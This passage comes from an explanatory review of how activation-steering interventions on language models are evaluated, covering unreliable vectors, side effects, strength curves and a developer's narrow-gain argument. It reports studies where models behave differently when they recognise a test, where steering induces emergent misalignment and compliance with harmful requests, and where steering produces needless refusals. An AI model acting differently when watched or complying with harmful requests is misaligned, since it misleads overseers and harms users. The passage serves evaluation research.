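| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

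Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and did not check the judge against human ratings, so the smaller differences may be noise. Even so, the results do not support a claim that the hallucination vector reduces hallucination in ordinary writing.

### New tasks, languages and longer conversations

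Even a vector that works well on one subject can have a weaker effect on another. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language-processing research and tested each on the other subject. In the nine cases where the vector had clearly worked on its original subject, it typically kept a little under half of its effect on the other.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing styles on two models. They tuned each steering vector on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used it to write summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, while "tweet style" became stronger. The researchers describe different judges for the two settings, so some of the change may come from the scoring.

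A target behaviour can also survive while the rest of the answer gets worse. Yang and colleagues tested vectors built from English examples on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference-in-means vector raised the concept rating by 0.31 in English and by the same amount in the other languages, so a test of the target concept alone would have found perfect transfer. But relevance fell by 0.61 in the other languages, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26. On the combined score, the vector kept 46% of its English gain, while the prompts written by DeepSeek kept all of theirs.

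Long conversations are harder still, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input and it can start to repeat them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a steered copy of a model as the assistant and an unsteered copy as the user, for five turns in the honesty test and ten in the compassion test. The researchers counted sentences that closely resembled earlier ones. They also measured repetition for an unsteered assistant, because it rises naturally as a conversation gets longer.

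### Inputs that move the wrong way

An intervention can raise the average score and still backfire on many inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They built steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from 36 datasets of two-option questions, with each dataset covering a different attitude or behaviour. For each dataset, they tried seven prompt types, built from combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and an answer already filled in. They tested each vector on 500 questions in the same format.

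The measure of answer propensity is the target answer's token score minus the other answer's. The steering effect is the change in this difference. If steering moves the difference from −1 to 0.5, the effect is +1.5, and the target answer's share of the two answers' combined probability rises from 27% to 62%.

All seven prompt types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. But steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

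A vector with no useful direction would push roughly half the inputs each way, so a third pushed the wrong way is evidence of a real but unreliable effect. If the effects were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 2.3 times their average. The share of inputs pushed the wrong way counts small and large pushes equally, and many pushes don't change the model's answer, so a report should also count the answers that changed in each direction. If a vector turned 60 of 500 answers towards the target and 25 away from it, the net gain would be seven percentage points, despite 25 new failures.

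Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that, on several of their 40 datasets, steering shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction for nearly half the inputs. On some datasets, much of the variation in steering's effect depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No". They had balanced these labels in the examples used to build the vectors, so balancing doesn't remove the problem. Researchers can check for it by swapping the labels in the test and reporting the results for each version separately.

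Newer models have similar problems. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths barely affected about a quarter of prompts. Extreme strengths moved almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found that the standard vector pointed the wrong way at most layers on three of four tasks. It counts an input as a failure if the steered model still favours the opposite answer. This could include inputs that steering moved in the right direction but not far enough, so its failure rates aren't comparable with the one-third figure.

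Azizi and colleagues also propose repairing the vector by removing the small part to which the model's output is most sensitive, typically 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. The repaired vector did better than the original in all 25 of their tests on generated text. Braun and colleagues offer a way to predict a vector's reliability before steering. Vectors are more reliable when the activation differences from individual examples point in similar directions.

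### Counting side effects

To find side effects, researchers run the model with and without the intervention on prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour.

| Side effect | What to count |
|---|---|
| Lost ability | Questions that only the original model gets right, and questions that only the modified one does |
| Needless refusals | Harmless requests that the model declines |
| Broken fluency | Repetition, incoherent text and answers that never end |
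| Unwanted new behaviour | Changes in flattery, bias, compliance with harmful requests and so on |

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) includes a simple check for needless refusals and disagreement, scoring the target behaviour on prompts that call for it and on prompts that don't. One vector for Llama 3.1 8B raised the score from 0.46 to 1.66 on the first kind and from 0.08 to 0.28 on the second, so the behaviour appeared mostly on prompts that called for it.

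Broken answers need to be counted separately because the main score can leave them out. In Raj's free-answer test, 12 of 288 matched sets had at least one answer that never finished, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj removed those sets before judging but reported their number, so readers can see that steering sometimes stopped the model from finishing an answer.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) looked for unwanted changes in behaviour by measuring nine areas of safety on three small models while steering for refusal, hallucination or bias. The paper summarises the side effects by squaring each change, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Changes of +8, −8, 0 and 0 points average zero, but this measure gives 5.7. Because this measure also counts improvements as side effects, readers still need the separate results to know whether the model got worse.

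Some changes were hard to anticipate. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. These are the largest changes among many combinations of method and model, so they don't show how large the changes usually are.

A side effect can be larger than the intended effect. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) studied vectors that researchers apply during fine-tuning. On all three models, the hallucination vector had a larger effect on how often attacks got past the model's refusals than on hallucination. The model became safer, but results differed across the safety benchmarks, so one benchmark would not have been enough.

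### Steering and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of unwanted new behaviour. Researchers first observed it when models fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector could have the same effect.

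The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding prompts, and averaged the difference between their activations. They then added this average difference to the original model's activations and gave the model harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The main score was the share of answers that a judge model rated as harmful and reasonably coherent.

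The original model's score was close to zero. The vector raised it in all 16 request categories and brought the overall score above the fine-tuned model's. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the score.

As steering strength increased, the score rose and then fell. It fell because the answers started to become incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as harmful. A researcher who saw only the score might think that very strong steering was safer. Reporting harmfulness and coherence separately would prevent this mistake.

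Cao and colleagues took their vectors from models they had trained on harmful examples, so the results don't show that a vector for politeness or honesty would have the same effect. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, which makes them better at detecting a loss of refusal than other kinds of misconduct. But the experiment gives a good reason to test any vector on topics far from the examples used to derive it.

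### Comparing methods along the whole curve

Raising an intervention's strength usually increases both the target behaviour and the side effects. Comparing two methods at one setting each can therefore favour the one with worse side effects. The table shows invented results for two methods, where the side effect is a loss of accuracy on unrelated questions.

| Strength | Method A: behaviour | Method A: accuracy lost | Method B: behaviour | Method B: accuracy lost |
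|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 35% | 1 point | 24% | 1 point |
| Medium | 50% | 3 points | 38% | 3 points |
| Strong | 60% | 8 points | 55% | 12 points |

A produces more of the behaviour than B at every strength and never loses more accuracy, but a paper that compared strong B with weak A could still report a 20-point lead for B.

Yang and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for every method with adjustable strength. Some weak settings improved unrelated scores. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these improvements, so they came from its direction rather than from a general benefit of slightly disturbing the model. A comparison limited to weak settings could miss the damage the same vector does when it is strong enough to be useful.

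Raj used the curve to set a rule for choosing a setting. The rule picks the setting that changes behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three ability tests by more than a fixed number of points. The lower end of the 95% interval had to stay within this limit. When Raj repeated the checks on new questions, 40 of 55 settings chosen with a three-point limit still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a one-point limit, only 9 of 24 did.

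The one-point result is partly due to the size of the tests. Suppose a harmless vector switches 8% of 1,500 answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.08/1,500), or 0.7 points, so the lower end of the confidence interval will usually fall more than one point below zero, and the vector will fail the test.

Staying within a budget also protects only the abilities that the budget covers. At Raj's three-point settings, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, which was not one of the three tests in the budget. The GSM8K test had just 64 questions, and the fall was clear in only 14 of 56 cases, but the average is large enough to worry about.

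### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that a prompt belongs to a test, and an inference-time intervention can make this recognition more likely. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions (instructions to reflect on one's own thinking) eliminated test recognition even in capable models. A system prompt instructing a model to examine its motives might therefore raise a safety score partly by making the scenario look like a test.

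*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered models towards or away from recognising tests, then measured how often they carried out harmful tasks involving plausible people or organisations.

| Model | No steering | More test recognition | Less test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

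Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when steering suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, so its ordinary score probably made it look safer than it was. The other two models did more harm when recognition increased, perhaps because they treated the task as an exercise with no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that recognition can turn safety scores into "optimistic upper bounds", but these results suggest that it can also make a model look less safe than it is.

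Steering a model away from recognising tests could also change its behaviour by damaging the model, so the experiment needs a control. In an Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, inhibiting a vector for test recognition moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random controls had much smaller effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned tests less and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content.

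It is difficult to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts unprompted remarks about testing and asks the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. A remark doesn't prove that recognition affected the answer. In an experiment on eight open-weight reasoning models, inserting such a remark a third of the way through the reasoning barely changed the answers on four benchmarks. The absence of remarks doesn't rule out an effect either. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to write code differently in tests. The difference remained after they suppressed every detected remark about testing.

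A more direct check is to write each request in two versions, one that looks like a benchmark question and one that looks like ordinary use. Suppose an intervention lowers harmful compliance from 20% to 8% on the first version but only from 20% to 17% on the second. Most of the gain then depends on features of the test, whether or not the model mentions them.

### When a narrow gain is enough

Training can produce narrow gains too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) found that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas transferred better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

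A developer may reasonably reply that a gain on one kind of task is enough for a product that mostly does that task. Suppose 97% of the messages to a travel company's chatbot are about bookings, and an intervention raises the success rate on those by eight percentage points but lowers it by 20 on the rest. The overall success rate still rises by about seven points, and it hardly matters to the company whether the method would help a medical assistant.

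This argument supports a claim about booking questions, not a claim that the model has become more helpful. It also requires a test on real booking conversations, since a gain on multiple-choice travel questions is no more relevant to the company than a gain on medical ones. If some of the unrelated messages come from travellers in danger, the company should test those separately and set a separate limit on how much worse those answers may become.
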